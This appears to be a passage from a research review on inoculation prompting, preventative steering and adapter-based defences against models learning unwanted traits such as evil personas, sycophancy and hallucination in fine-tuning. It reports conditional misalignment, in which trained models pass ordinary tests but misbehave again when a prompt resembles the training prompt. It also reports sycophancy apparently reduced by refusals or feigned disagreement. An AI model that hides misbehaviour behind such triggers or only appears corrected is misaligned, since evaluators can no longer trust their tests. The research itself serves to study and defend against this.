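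the similarity between the direction in which training pushes the activations and the persona vector. A positive value means that training pushes towards the trait.

| | Similarity to the evil direction | Loss on the evil answers |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.0122 | 3.703 |
| Inoculation prompts | 0.0023 | 3.358 |
| Preventative steering | −0.0214 | 3.968 |

Inoculation lowered the loss and almost eliminated the push towards the trait, as the usual explanation predicts. Preventative steering raised the loss and reversed the push. This fits the example above, in which the researchers add more of the trait than is needed to fit the data and the weights learn to compensate. The reversal may also explain why steering removed much of an evil trait that a model had already learned, while inoculation removed little or none of it.

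The researchers then changed the gradient directly. When they forced its component along the evil direction to point away from the trait, the score after one pass through the evil data fell from 90.0 to 0.5. When they forced it toward the trait during training on ordinary data, the score rose from 0 to 97.7, although the model's answers also became much less coherent. The same changes along a random direction had no effect. This is strong evidence that the gradient's component along the persona vector can determine whether a model learns the trait.

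However, it isn't the whole explanation. Removing the component entirely hardly helped an undefended model, which still scored 89.6. It weakened but did not eliminate the protection that steering provided, and it did not affect the protection from inoculation. Models can evidently learn the trait through other directions. This is reason to doubt that CAFT would work with a single direction, though CAFT can remove several and also removes them from the activations themselves.

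The measurement also correctly predicted, before any fine-tuning, that an evil vector would protect against sycophancy but that a sycophancy vector would not protect against evil. It was less reliable for hallucination, where the gradient reversed strongly but the score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0.

These measure the training signal, so they are closer to the mechanism than a count of bad answers. But they don't identify the computations the finished model uses to choose an answer.

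### Misbehaviour that returns with the right prompt

Inoculation also creates a third lesson that fits the training data, which is to misbehave when the prompt resembles the ones used in training. A model that learned this would pass the usual tests, because they leave out the inoculation prompt. It might still be capable of the unwanted behaviour, and a similar prompt could trigger it.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt about a malicious, evil assistant, then tried other prompts. Harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought back misaligned answers. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

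A second experiment fine-tuned models on 90 answers that matched facts about Adolf Hitler, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the models said they were Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same unusual format as those 90 answers. The researchers inoculated ten models with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and nine of them then rarely or never claimed to be Hitler by default. With the inoculation prompt restored, those nine claimed to be Hitler almost 100% of the time. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the behaviour back at substantial rates. This happened much less with a different inoculation prompt, so the size of the problem is hard to predict.

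Riché and Warncke make the related point in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that any change of prompt between training and testing can make a learned trait appear less often. This effect can't explain all of the protection, because when Grant and colleagues used random or neutral prompts instead of evil ones, the models learned at least 95% as much of the trait as without a defence. But changing the system prompt at test time removed most of the evil behaviour that remained after inoculation or steering, so the training context had some effect.

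Mixing in harmless data can hide misalignment in the same way. GPT-4o fine-tuned on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversations gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 25% when Dubiński and colleagues asked for the answers in a format that resembled code. The selected examples that Kaczér and colleagues recommend could have the same weakness.

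It isn't clear how far this applies to Anthropic's training, in which the model learns from its own answers and writes out its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues imitated the first condition by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers it had written itself. The inoculation prompt then brought back misalignment in about 12% of answers, compared with 22% when another model had written the training answers. Similar prompts no longer brought it back. But training on its own answers did not help Qwen3-32B. Adding written reasoning reduced the problem without removing it.

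A model can show less of a bad behaviour without having learned the wanted one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that placing the inoculation prompt after the user's message reduced agreement with users' mistakes by an average of 20.9 percentage points, which would look like success in a test that counted only agreement. But the models genuinely corrected the mistake in fewer than 0.6% of cases. More often, they refused, gave no usable answer, or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's wrong answer or reasoning.

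### Attempts to remove the switch

Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. They first train the adapter to produce only the unwanted trait, then freeze it and attach it to the model while a second adapter learns from the flawed data. They discard the first adapter after training. Because no prompt can restore the discarded adapter, they argue that this method is more likely to remove a trait than to hide it.

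In three setups where inoculation prompts left many hidden triggers, the researchers found none added by the basic version of the method. A frozen adapter with random weights gave no protection, which shows that the trait an adapter carries matters. An automated search for harmful prompts also found no new triggers, though the researchers call this weak evidence. The method suppressed more of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did, and two variants that better preserved that trait had more triggers. The method's average advantage over existing methods is also uncertain.

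In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues use varied prompts, including some that don't ask for the unwanted trait, instead of one fixed prompt. In six setups, they report more leakage of the trait when training left out prompts that negated the request.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses a newly learned word that users can't reproduce by typing ordinary text. In tests, it greatly reduced cheating at programming in two of three models, but it did not work for sycophancy or rude replies. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves the inoculation to a stage before fine-tuning. In one comparison, this reduced the rate of misaligned answers to questions outside the training subject from 41% to 17%. Ordinary inoculation prompting did about as well on those questions and better on questions within the subject.

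To understand why certain prompts bring the behaviour back, *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the hidden activations that different prompts produced just before the model answered. Prompts that brought back more of the behaviour produced activations closer to those from the inoculated training prompts. This similarity predicted the behaviour better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The study covered two behaviours in two sizes of Qwen2.5, and the evidence is only correlational. Patching the activations from one prompt into a run with another would directly test whether they cause the behaviour.
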